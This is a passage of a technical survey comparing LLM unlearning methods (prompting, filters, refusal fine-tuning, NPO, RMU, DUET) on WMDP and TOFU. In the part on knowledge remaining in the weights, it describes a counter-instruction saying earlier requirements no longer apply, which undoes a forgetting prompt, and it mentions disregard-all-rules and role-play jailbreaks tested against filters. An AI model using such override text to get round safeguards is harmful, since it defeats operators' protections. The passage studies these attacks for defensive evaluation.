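The main model was Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better. MMLU's virology and computer security questions are close in topic to the forgotten material. MT-Bench rates conversation on a ten-point scale. The figures for RMU and SSD come from Li and colleagues. SSD is an older method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set.

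| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 7.10 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 5.48 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 6.81 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 6.48 |

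Guessing scores 25% on these questions. RMU removed 84% of the untouched model's advantage over guessing in biology, and the filter removed 42%. But the filter did much less damage to related knowledge, leaving virology accuracy at 48.2%, while RMU reduced it to the level of guessing. A stricter filter would presumably block more questions in both subjects, so testing one setting per method can't show which has the better trade-off. The instruction lowered biology accuracy about as much as the filter did, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, so the filter is clearly better than the instruction on this model.

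Thaker and colleagues also report that filtering beat RMU by about 10 points on chemistry. That comparison should be left out because the RMU model was most likely never trained to forget chemistry. Its chemistry score is 45.8, the same as the unmodified model's.

Thaker and colleagues first trained a classifier on the documents that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning, but it recognized WMDP questions no better than chance. They then trained another on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. With this classifier as the filter, the biology score fell to 31.7, level with RMU, while virology stayed at 49.4. Cybersecurity was still at 39.8. They are rightly cautious about the result, because RMU was not trained on any WMDP questions, while the classifier was trained on hundreds and may partly have learned to distinguish the two datasets by style. However, an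 operator with real user queries could train a filter on those.

### Sensitivity to wording, and prompts that a model learns to write

An obvious objection to instructions is that their results depend heavily on the wording. Thaker and colleagues needed some trial and error to find theirs. They reply that fine-tuning also takes a good deal of adjustment, which is true but doesn't help someone who has to choose an instruction and rely on it.

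The plain instruction did not do well in reruns on WMDP. When Kim and colleagues had Zephyr-7B write out its answers, the instruction lowered biology accuracy by 10 points and MMLU by as much. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to larger models, and the trend from the Harry Potter experiment didn't hold. The instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3's biology score from 83.6 to 68.4, but GPT-4.1's only from 88.8 to 85.0. If the instruction applies only to queries that could help to create a weapon, a capable model may be following it correctly when it answers, because WMDP's questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous knowledge.

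Adding examples to a prompt can work where an instruction alone doesn't. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) introduced this approach, which relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. The prompt contains an optional instruction, then some inputs with their labels, then the query. The paper applies this to text classification, such as marking reviews as positive or negative, and includes the example to be forgotten with its label flipped. This shifts the prediction for that example away from what the model had learned, without changing the weights.

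*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this tests classification more than knowledge, and that steering a model toward wrong outputs isn't forgetting. The second point seems right if the goal is to match a retrained model, since a classifier that had never seen a particular glowing review would probably still label it positive. But the method does well on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where a wrong answer counts as success.

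Wang and colleagues' own system, CAP, trains a second, small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write a short prefix for each query. Because a prefix consists of whole words, small continuous changes can't improve it as they can improve weights. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, which trains the small model to produce prefixes that earn a high reward. The reward is high when the main model's answer departs from the correct one on forget-set questions and matches it on the others, and it also includes a term for the prefix's length. The main model, which was Llama-2-7B during training, stays frozen. The same small model then wrote prefixes for every other main model, including ones that users can reach only through an interface.

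The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Untouched | Instruction | In-context unlearning | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 / 54.1 | 53.1 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 44.5 | 24.8 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6 / 79.5 | 68.7 / 66.8 | 46.0 / 69.1 | 32.5 / 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8 / 84.7 | 85.0 / 80.1 | 38.6 / 81.5 | 35.9 / 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 / 84.5 | 68.4 / 79.8 | 33.2 / 79.9 | 30.3 / 82.4 |

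In the same experiments, NPO reached 43.1 / 48.6 on Zephyr-7B and 33.8 / 71.2 on Qwen2.5-14B. CAP did better on both measures for both models. On GPT-4.1, the flipped examples came within three points of CAP in biology and preserved slightly more MMLU accuracy, without a trained prompt writer. A weak result for the instruction baseline is therefore poor evidence of what prompting in general can do, and papers that include only a one-line instruction use a weak baseline.

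CAP addresses the objection about wording by taking the choice away from the operator, but the wording still matters. Zephyr scored 24.8 on the biology questions when prefixes of 16 tokens were allowed, compared with 29.8 for 8 tokens and 26.1 for 32. CAP also brings back a training stage and adds a generation step to every query, so it is hardly a simple baseline.

### Growing forget lists

Thaker and colleagues concede that a filter may become slower and less accurate as the list of topics grows, and that this could give fine-tuning an advantage. For example, their own Llama-2-7B filter failed at ten names.

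In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang studied the problem for deletion requests that arrive one after another. They first reran the 2024 filters on newer models, which evidently didn't make up for crude filter prompts. With the two WMDP questions unchanged, Qwen3-14B flagged only 47% of the biology questions and also 28% of MMLU. On TOFU, they applied the yes-or-no filter to the question instead of the answer and gave it the full list of names. Llama-3-8B caught 51% of the questions about the forgotten 10% of authors and wrongly blocked 15% of the others.

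The trained classifier caught every forget-set question and blocked none of the others in the original language, but it caught only 49% of forget-set questions in French and 11% in Russian. Thaker and colleagues' honest user could well write in French, so this failure doesn't require an attacker.

For each request, ICCU's own filter groups the forget-set questions by similarity, has a language model write one refusal rule in plain English for each group, and discards the questions. When a query arrives, the system measures its distance from the nearest group, using a numerical representation of meaning that works across languages. Distant queries go straight to the main model. For a close query, a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether any of them applies, so it doesn't have to read more rules per query as the repository grows.

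This filter caught between 93% and 97% of the WMDP questions in each subject and blocked about 3% of MMLU questions. In a longer test on TOFU, Pan and Wang added 20 requests to forget five authors each, ending with 400 rules. The refusal rate for an earlier request never changed by more than two percentage points, and the system refused 2% to 5% of questions about authors it was meant to keep.

Fine-tuning also works poorly on long lists. When Pan and Wang unlearned biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn from Qwen3-14B, NPO reduced biology accuracy from 79.6% to 26.3%, but MMLU fell from 74.7% to 25.1%, which is no better than guessing. RMU ended at 46.1% on biology and 59.9% on MMLU, while the filter reached 27.1% and 73.1%. Kim and colleagues also ran 20 successive requests and found that NPO became unusable after a few, while RMU's general performance declined gradually to about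 three quarters of its original level. These results favor a good filter for growing lists, though a one-line filter prompt is not good enough.

Kim and colleagues' own system, CURE, checks answers instead of questions. The main model drafts an answer, and a text search retrieves the stored forget-set entries most similar to the question and the draft. A small trained add-on to the model then checks whether the draft reveals any of them and, if it does, rewrites the answer. Responses took 1.32 times as long on average. On the indirect TOFU questions, leakage fell from 15.6% to 4.8% with no loss on the retained authors, so checking the answer against stored facts catches leaks that a search for names would miss.

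On WMDP, Zephyr-7B with CURE chose one of the four offered answers 97% of the time but was right on only 0.08% of the biology questions. A model with no knowledge of biology would get about 25% right by guessing. The system scores far lower because it has access to the correct answer and avoids it. A user who asked the same question repeatedly might be able to work out the answer by elimination.

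### The knowledge stays in the weights

The most common objection in principle to guardrails is that the model still encodes the knowledge to be unlearned. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, classes guardrails as behavioral and warns that adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning may recover that knowledge. *ICCU* lists this among its limitations.

Defenders of guardrails answer that fine-tuning often has the same defect. Thaker and colleagues cite other researchers who extracted information about the novels from Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuned model. Pan and Wang add that changing the weights damages the model's other abilities, whereas an operator can withdraw a single rule at any time. These replies weaken the case for fine-tuning, but they don't establish that an instruction is just as hard to undo.

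The objection holds for a plain instruction. *Distinguishable Deletion* attacks its prompting baseline by appending one sentence saying that the earlier requirements no longer apply. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) measured the effect of a similar sentence on Llama-3.2-3B. They asked 500 questions about Harry Potter and scored the overlap between each reply and the true answer. The untouched model scored 40.0. A carefully written instruction to forget reduced this to 4.5, and the counter-instruction brought it back to 37.6. Separate filters fare better because the user's sentence can't switch them off. Pan and Wang wrapped TOFU questions in an order to disregard all previous rules, and in a role-play jailbreak, and their filter still caught at least 94% of the forget-set questions.

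DUET tries to keep the behavior of the instructed model and get rid of the instruction. Thaker and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that prompted replies could serve as fine-tuning data, and Zhong and colleagues go a step further by copying the scores behind the replies. Their technique is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both begin as the same model. The teacher sees the instruction $p$ followed by the question $x$, and the student sees only $x$. Write $z^i$ for a logit, the raw score that a model gives to token $i$ as the next token before converting scores into probabilities. The loss is

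$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DUET}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f \cup D_r}\left[\sum_{i \in C_K(x)} h\big(z^i_\theta(x),\; z^i_{\text{ref}}(p \oplus x)\big)\right],$$

where $p \oplus x$ is the instruction joined to the question, and $C_K(x)$ contains the $K$ tokens that the teacher scores highest, usually 1,000. The function $h$ is a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences and only linearly with large ones, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate.

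The teacher responds to a forget-set question by giving its highest scores to words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and the student learns to do the same. The instruction should make little difference on a retain-set question, so the same loss trains the student to keep its original behavior there. The method doesn't need answers or written refusals. For Harry Potter, it used 100 questions about the books and a similarly small retain set. Together these contain about 2,200 tokens, compared with about 1.4 million in the novels.

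The prompted teacher did slightly better than the student trained to imitate it. The teacher scored 4.5 on the 500 questions, where lower is better, against the student's 6.0, and 80.1 on retained knowledge, against 78.3. Zhong and colleagues also report an MMLU score of 61.46 for the teacher both with and without the instruction. An exact match to two decimal places would be remarkable, so this figure is weak evidence that the instruction is harmless. Training did make the student resistant to the counter-instruction, which raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3, because the student's prompt contained no earlier instruction to cancel.

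Fine-tuning the same model on written refusals had almost no effect, leaving the score at 37.8. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer information in the teacher's scores, but their results only partly support this. With $K = 1$, where the student copies the score of a single token, forgetting was just as strong, at 5.7, but retained knowledge dropped to 63.2. The richer target therefore seems to better explain why DUET preserves other knowledge than why it forgets.

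The quality of the student depends on the instruction given to the teacher. Distilling a short instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter gave 10.1, while distilling an instruction to refuse everything gave 25.6 but cut retained knowledge to 50.5. The wording therefore matters during training instead of during use, so an operator can at least test the result before release. DUET does change the weights, as the objection requires, but the student learns how an instructed model begins its replies, which gives no particular reason to think the plot of the novels has been removed from the weights.

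## Does training a model to say "I don't know" match unlearning of fictional facts?

Fine-tuning on written refusals barely changed Zhong and colleagues' Harry Potter model, but the same technique can make a model trained on TOFU's fictional authors refuse nearly everything. Whether that counts as unlearning depends on which of TOFU's two scores is used. Forget quality measures how close the model is to the retrained model, and model utility measures how much knowledge it retains.

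### The truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues wanted to catch models that no longer recite an answer but still prefer it to the alternatives. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same format. They use the paraphrase because fine-tuning had inflated the probability of the original wording. The truth ratio is

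$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is the typical probability of one token. A low ratio means that the model favors the truth.

The paraphrased answer to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre names historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers names romance. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model gives the paraphrase a typical token probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24. The wrong answers average 0.30, so the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. A retrained model might give the paraphrase 0.40 and the wrong answers 0.50, 0.44, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.36. Its ratio is 0.42/0.40 = 1.05, and romance is more likely than historical fiction.

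Forget quality has no target value for the ratio. Maini and colleagues compute it for every forget-set question under both the unlearned and the retrained model, which gives two lists of numbers. For any value $t$, let $F_u(t)$ and $F_r(t)$ be the fractions of the two lists that are no greater than $t$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between them,

$$D = \sup_t |F_u(t) - F_r(t)|,$$

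and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. By the standard large-sample formula, a model passes the 0.05 threshold with a gap of up to about 0.30 on the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% forget set, but only about 0.10 on the 400 in its 10% set, so the test is much stricter on the larger set. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) reports p-values of $1.9\times10^{-4}$ at 1% and $2.2\times10^{-20}$ at 10% for the model before any unlearning, yet the gap calculated from those figures is smaller at 10%. A high p-value on 40 questions is weak evidence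 of a match, because it means only that the test found no difference.

### Model utility

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio and ROUGE-L recall on each of three datasets, which cover the retained authors, real authors and world facts. ROUGE-L recall is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Before taking the mean, they rescale the truth ratio to $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$ so that favoring the truth raises the score.

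A single very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the nine scores are 0.7 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.62 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. A model that declines to answer questions about retained authors has a ROUGE score near zero on those questions, so refusing too often can bring its utility close to zero even if it has lost no knowledge.

Later papers keep the names of these scores but sometimes change the formulas. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities. *TULIP* (2026) defines model utility as an average of ROUGE-L recall alone, and a single zero lowers this average far less than it lowers the original score. Scores from different papers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the methods.

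### Why a refusal hardly moves the truth ratio

Forget quality does not directly penalize refusals, even though the retrained model guesses instead of refusing. The calculation uses only the probabilities of six prepared sentences. As Mekala and colleagues point out, it does not use the model's actual replies.

The handicap arises because IDK fine-tuning mainly changes how a reply begins. In the example, all six sentences open in much the same way, so their probabilities fall together. If the typical token probability falls by a fifth in each, the paraphrase drops to 0.48 and the average wrong answer to 0.24, so the ratio is still 0.5. The model now refuses to answer, but historical fiction is still as probable relative to romance as it was before.

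Measurements fit this explanation. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to say "I don't know" in response to questions about 10% of the fictional authors. Its replies then had almost no wording in common with the true answers (ROUGE score of 0.01), but the average token probability of those answers was still 0.74. NPO with a retain term lowered that probability to 0.13.

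*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports average truth ratios for the same task. The ratio was 0.508 before unlearning and 0.669 in the retrained model. A refusal baseline, described in the paper as DPO toward "I don't know", raised it only to 0.530, or 14% of the way to the retrained model's ratio. NPO raised it to 0.596, about 55% of the way, and the proportions were similar on the newer Qwen3-8B.

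A model that is evenly unsure would not pass either. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) compares two versions of an unlearning method. One gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities, so many of its truth ratios are near 1. The retrained model's ratios are more extreme, because it gives some wrong answers much higher probability than the truth and others much lower. The unlearning version with more extreme ratios scored better.

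Scores based on written answers penalize refusal more directly. Lu and colleagues rate a method higher the closer its ROUGE scores are to the retrained model's. On forget-set questions, the retrained model scored 0.381, presumably in large part because it repeated words from the question. The refusal baseline scored 0.028, so by this measure it had forgotten too much.

### Is the retrained model's guess worth imitating?

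If the aim is to imitate a retrained model, the guess is the right target by definition. There is also a privacy argument for the guess. Lu and colleagues object that a trained refusal, like a filter's, makes it obvious whose data the operator has removed. Mekala and colleagues similarly argue that nonsensical answers may help an attacker determine what was in the training data.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should refuse to answer. They had GPT-4o check the retrained model's answers about the forgotten 10% of authors, and it judged 74% to be hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. For example, the dataset says Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, but the retrained model called him a renowned makeup artist. If a real person had asked for deletion, readers might believe and spread such a false answer, and the person might have to disclose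 the true facts to correct it. Yuan and colleagues add that nobody could find every relevant document in a real training corpus, so outside a benchmark there is usually no retrained model to imitate.

Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misinformation. They suggest training the model on several different wrong answers, so that it isn't confident in any of them. They would then filter out low-confidence output, which would bring back a kind of refusal at the last step.

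The guess is probably also an artifact of the benchmark. TOFU's retain set has at least 3,600 questions about obscure authors, and every one has a definite answer, so fine-tuning on it presumably teaches a model to always give one. A model retrained on data that included some admissions of ignorance might well decline to answer about Montenegro too. For a chatbot that answers questions about real people, a refusal seems clearly better than a guess.

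### IDK fine-tuning at 1%, 5% and 10%

Maini and colleagues tested IDK fine-tuning with a retain term. They called it preference optimization, which is confusing because it doesn't use the actual DPO loss, which they had tried and found unstable. With Llama-2-7B and the 1% forget set, none of their four methods got a forget quality above 0.01, and none reached 0.05 even when training was doubled to ten epochs, or passes through the forget set. During IDK fine-tuning, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then utility recovered while forget quality decayed.

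Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs and plotted each method at its best epoch for forget quality, a generous comparison. With 1% of the data to forget, some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, while NPO's variants came close to 1. At 5%, only NPO variants passed. At 10%, IDK fine-tuning with a retain term failed along with every other baseline, and only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of its utility. Their synthetic classification task gave a similar result. The equivalent of IDK fine-tuning there, which replaced labels with coin flips, was the only method that didn't come close to the retrained model on the forget data, since a model that has never seen those examples can still make informed guesses about them.

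Yuan and colleagues add measures of repetition, similarity of meaning and factual correctness to model utility. They replace forget quality with forget efficacy, which is 1 minus the average of five measures of how much of the true answer survives. Forget efficacy is calculated without a retrained model. The table gives utility followed by forget efficacy on Llama-2-7B, with higher values better for both.

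| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| DPO toward refusals, with retain term | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| IDK fine-tuning with retain term | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Maximum entropy with retain term | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |

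The zeros come from the model refusing every question. After IDK fine-tuning on the 5% set, the ROUGE score was 0.01 on retained authors and 0.00 on world facts, but the average token probability of the correct answers about retained authors was still 0.74. An ordinary retain term raises the probability of those answers, but it doesn't stop the refusal from becoming even more probable, because all the questions look alike.

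Yuan and colleagues replace the retain term with answer preservation, which trains the model on retain-set questions to make the refusal less likely and the real answer more likely. The training signal gets stronger as the refusal's probability rises relative to the answer's. This change alone raised utility at 5% from zero to 0.75. The average token probability of the forgotten answers stayed at about 0.7, so there is no reason to expect answer preservation to raise forget quality.

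IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation also worked on real people whom Llama-3-8B already knew. After unlearning 20 of them, utility on similar people fell from 0.61 to 0.53, whereas it fell to zero with an ordinary retain term. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, still fell from 51% to 34%. On repeated TOFU requests, the method remained stable until the forgotten authors greatly outnumbered the retained ones, and adding unrelated instruction data largely fixed the instability.

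Maximum entropy, another of Yuan and colleagues' methods, scores highest on forget efficacy. It trains the model toward giving every next token the same probability on forget-set text. They leave the repetition measure out of forget efficacy because an unlearned model may produce random content. A reply of random tokens therefore isn't penalized for being unreadable, though users would probably prefer "I don't know".

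Other experiments suggest that training a model to refuse doesn't always make it refuse everything. Lu and colleagues' refusal baseline, also on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the authors forgotten, kept a ROUGE score of 0.80 on retained authors, against 0.90 before unlearning. NPO fell to 0.32. On a combined score that rewards closeness to the retrained model on forgotten, retained and test questions, the refusal baseline reached 0.55 and NPO 0.24, even though the score penalizes refusals. On Qwen3-8B the two scored about the same, at 0.67 and 0.64. But 0.55 isn't a strong result, since the Llama model scores 0.46 before any unlearning and Lu and colleagues' own method reached 0.82.

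### Plausible substitutes for the refusal

Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes the preferred answer. Mekala and colleagues prompt the model itself to rewrite each forget-set answer several times with different facts, then train it to prefer these rewrites to the original answer, with a retain term in the loss. They also test the same loss with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the replacement text.

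The table gives forget quality, then model utility, then the fraction of replies to forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question. The figures are averages over three runs with Llama 2.

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.0 / 0.62 / 0.97 | 1.0 / 0.62 / 0.98 | 1.0 / 0.62 / 1.00 |
| DPO toward "I don't know" | 0.60 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.59 / 0.65 |
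| NPO | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.20 |
| AltPO | 0.94 / 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.26 / 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.62 / 0.86 |

DPO toward "I don't know" passes the 0.05 threshold at every forget-set size here, although Zhang and colleagues' version failed at 5% and 10% and Yuan and colleagues' version lost all utility. The methods are described almost identically, so the different results must come from settings such as the weight of the retain term and the length of training. Unlike plain IDK fine-tuning, DPO can lower the probability of the true answer and so change the truth ratio.

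Every forget quality in the bottom three rows is above the threshold, so the test doesn't reliably separate any of these methods from the retrained model. Their ranking by p-value therefore means little. The written replies differ much more. At 10%, NPO has a forget quality of 0.68, but only a fifth of its replies make sense. Forget quality doesn't reflect this, because the nonsense isn't among the six prepared sentences.

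AltPO is hardly more complicated than refusal training and suits the aim of imitating a retrained model much better. But it works by deliberately teaching the model false biographies, so the objection to invented answers fully applies.

### "I don't know" in models that reason first

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a fact the model was meant to forget can appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning to TOFU's 4,000 questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be about a real author, collected the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on the rewritten question, and had GPT-4o write similar reasoning for the original question about a fictional author. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the resulting dataset.

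Yoon and colleagues tried three forms of IDK fine-tuning. Answer IDK replaces only the final answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss, so a model could still reason that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a civil engineer before answering "I don't know." Direct IDK replaces the reasoning with a brief refusal. Reasoned IDK trains on coherent reasoning about the question that reaches no conclusion. Reasoned IDK gave the best balance between forgetting and utility. This is likely because it changes the model's behavior least, since the model still reasons before every reply.

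They measure what remains in the reasoning by matching each step of the original chain with the most similar step in the new one, because comparing whole chains can miss steps that were only reordered. They also found that suppressing the reasoning when running the model could bring back forgotten answers, even when unlearning looked successful with reasoning on. A score from one way of running a model therefore may not hold for another.

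### Erasing first and refusing afterwards

*Distinguishable Deletion* tries to get the benefits of both approaches. It trains the model to lose its confidence on forget-set text and then uses the lack of confidence to trigger a refusal. Its measure of confidence is an energy computed from the logits $z_v$ of all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, in its simplest form

$$E = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}.$$

Large logits give low energy, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model has an answer available. Training raises the energy above one margin on forget-set text and keeps it below another on retain-set text. When answering a question, the system drafts an answer, averages the draft's highest token energies, and replaces the draft with a refusal if the average exceeds a threshold.

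High energy alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability. The paper's erasing score is better evidence because it includes the probability of the paraphrased answer. For Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of the authors forgotten, that score was 9.55, compared with 6.63 for NPO and 6.12 for DPO, while the score for retained knowledge fell only from 7.46 to 7.43.

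The paper also has a language model grade the replies to forgotten questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. DPO scored 7.28 and NPO 1.01. This grading penalizes invented answers, whereas measuring closeness to the retrained model rewards them, so the same refusal baseline can rank high in one paper and low in another. DPO had the best overall score of the earlier methods on four of the six models. If its preferred answers were refusals, as is usual on TOFU, that is a good result for the refusal baseline. However, the overall score is lenient. The untouched Llama-3.1-8B gets 5.58, more than NPO's 5.44, with almost no erasure.

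### Where the baseline is competitive

IDK fine-tuning is a poor choice for passing TOFU's forget-quality test when the forget set is 5% or 10% of the data, and its results at 1% are doubtful. DPO toward refusals is more likely to pass, but its results are contradictory, which makes it unreliable without careful tuning.

If the goal is a model that withholds the forgotten facts and still answers other questions, IDK fine-tuning with an ordinary retain term is competitive with NPO on the 1% forget set. On the 5% and 10% sets, it needs something that specifically discourages refusals on retained questions. With answer preservation, which does this, it has higher utility than NPO at every size and lower forget efficacy only at 10%, by 0.03.

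## Does refusal training match unlearning of hazardous knowledge?

On TOFU, papers judged refusals differently depending on which score they used. WMDP offers fewer scores to choose from. Few researchers can afford to retrain a model without the hazardous text, so they judge forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A model trained to refuse would decline those questions in a chat, so how it compares with unlearning depends on how the scoring treats a refusal.

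### Why a refusal alone doesn't lower the score

Li and colleagues count the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. If $z_k$ is the logit of letter $k$, that answer is

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{\text{A},\text{B},\text{C},\text{D}\}} z_k.$$

Every other token drops out of the calculation, including the ones that would begin a refusal, and guessing scores about 25%.

Suppose the right answer is B, and the untouched model gives B a probability of 0.60 and A, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Refusal training then moves 99% of the probability to openings such as "I'm sorry". If the letters' probabilities shrink in proportion, B falls to 0.006 and A to 0.002. The model would now refuse in conversation, but B is still the most probable letter, so the answer still counts as correct. IDK fine-tuning could therefore leave the WMDP score almost unchanged.

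To lower the score to 25%, training has to change how the model ranks the answer letters. Removing the knowledge would do this, but so would giving the model a fixed preference for one letter or damaging it generally. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is reasonable for a model that hasn't been trained against such questions, but much weaker for one whose training pushed it toward a low score.

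Li and colleagues score MMLU, their test of general ability, in the same way. This scoring prevents refusals from being mistaken for forgetting, but it also hides overcautious refusals. A model that needlessly refuses ordinary biology questions can keep its MMLU score because its ranking of the answer letters stays the same there too.

### RMU's original competitors

RMU lowered WMDP scores on larger models as well as on Zephyr-7B. On Yi-34B, Li and colleagues reported that it lowered biology accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU only from 72.6% to 70.6%. On Mixtral-8x7B, biology fell from 74.8% to 34.0% and MMLU from 68.2% to 67.1%. They concluded that unlearning is a practical way to reduce malicious use.

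The comparison of RMU with other methods covered only Zephyr-7B and three competitors: LLMU, an early gradient-ascent method for language models; SCRUB, a method first developed for classifiers; and SSD. LLMU left biology accuracy at 59.5% while cutting MMLU from 58.1% to 44.7%. SCRUB lowered biology accuracy to 43.8% and MMLU to 51.2%. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation, LLMU scored 1.00 and SCRUB 1.43, against 7.33 for the original model, so neither left a model that could hold a useful conversation. SSD, which scored 5.48, was the only competitor that left a passable chatbot, but it removed much less knowledge than RMU.

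Li and colleagues call refusal training the primary safeguard against harmful requests, but they left it out of their baselines on the grounds that jailbreaks get around it. This is a good reason to want a method that removes the knowledge, but beating three weak baselines doesn't show that a score near 25% requires removing it. As separate evidence of removal, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the RMU model's activations, and these picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They conceded, however, that RMU changes just three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

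### A refusal baseline fitted to the benchmark

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, made the missing comparison on Zephyr-7B. They trained the refusal baseline with DPO, which needs pairs of answers, but WMDP contains only documents. So they had a version of GPT-4 write four-option questions from the documents, ten per article, until they had about 10,000 from each collection. They told it to write questions that someone could answer without seeing the article.

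For questions from the hazardous biology papers, the preferred answer was one of 80 refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the rejected answer was the correct option. For questions from the harmless biology papers, the correct option was preferred and a refusal was rejected. The training data contained hazardous questions, harmless questions and ordinary chatbot conversations in a 50:25:25 ratio. Łucki and colleagues limited the refusals to the topics being unlearned because training the model to refuse every kind of harmful request would have made the comparison less fair.

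They trained NPO on the same hazardous questions, with the harmless questions and conversations as its retain data. For RMU, they used the model that Li and colleagues published. They left out ECO, which has better WMDP scores, because it works by detecting hazardous prompts and so amounts to a filter. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Measure | Untouched | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
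| WMDP biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, best intermediate layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Refusal training matched the specialized methods on the measure that Li and colleagues used when they introduced RMU. With 1,273 biology questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the differences between the three methods are too small to rank them. The differences on MMLU are much larger. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, and RMU lost 3% of the original model's advantage over guessing, while NPO lost 18% and refusal training lost 25%.

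The refusal baseline probably did so well under a scoring rule that ignores refusals because of how Łucki and colleagues built the training pairs. Their prompts used the benchmark's layout, ending in "Answer:", and each rejected answer began with the correct letter. DPO therefore lowered the probability of the token that the WMDP score depends on. The score ended up slightly above 25% instead of far below it, which suggests that training scrambled the model's choices without teaching it to avoid the correct letter. IDK fine-tuning on the same questions would have had no term that acts directly on the letter.

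This also gave refusal training and NPO an advantage over RMU, which was trained on plain documents rather than exam questions. However, the tuning may have favored RMU. Łucki and colleagues describe their search over settings for DPO and NPO as limited, so a more careful search might have preserved more of the models' general ability.

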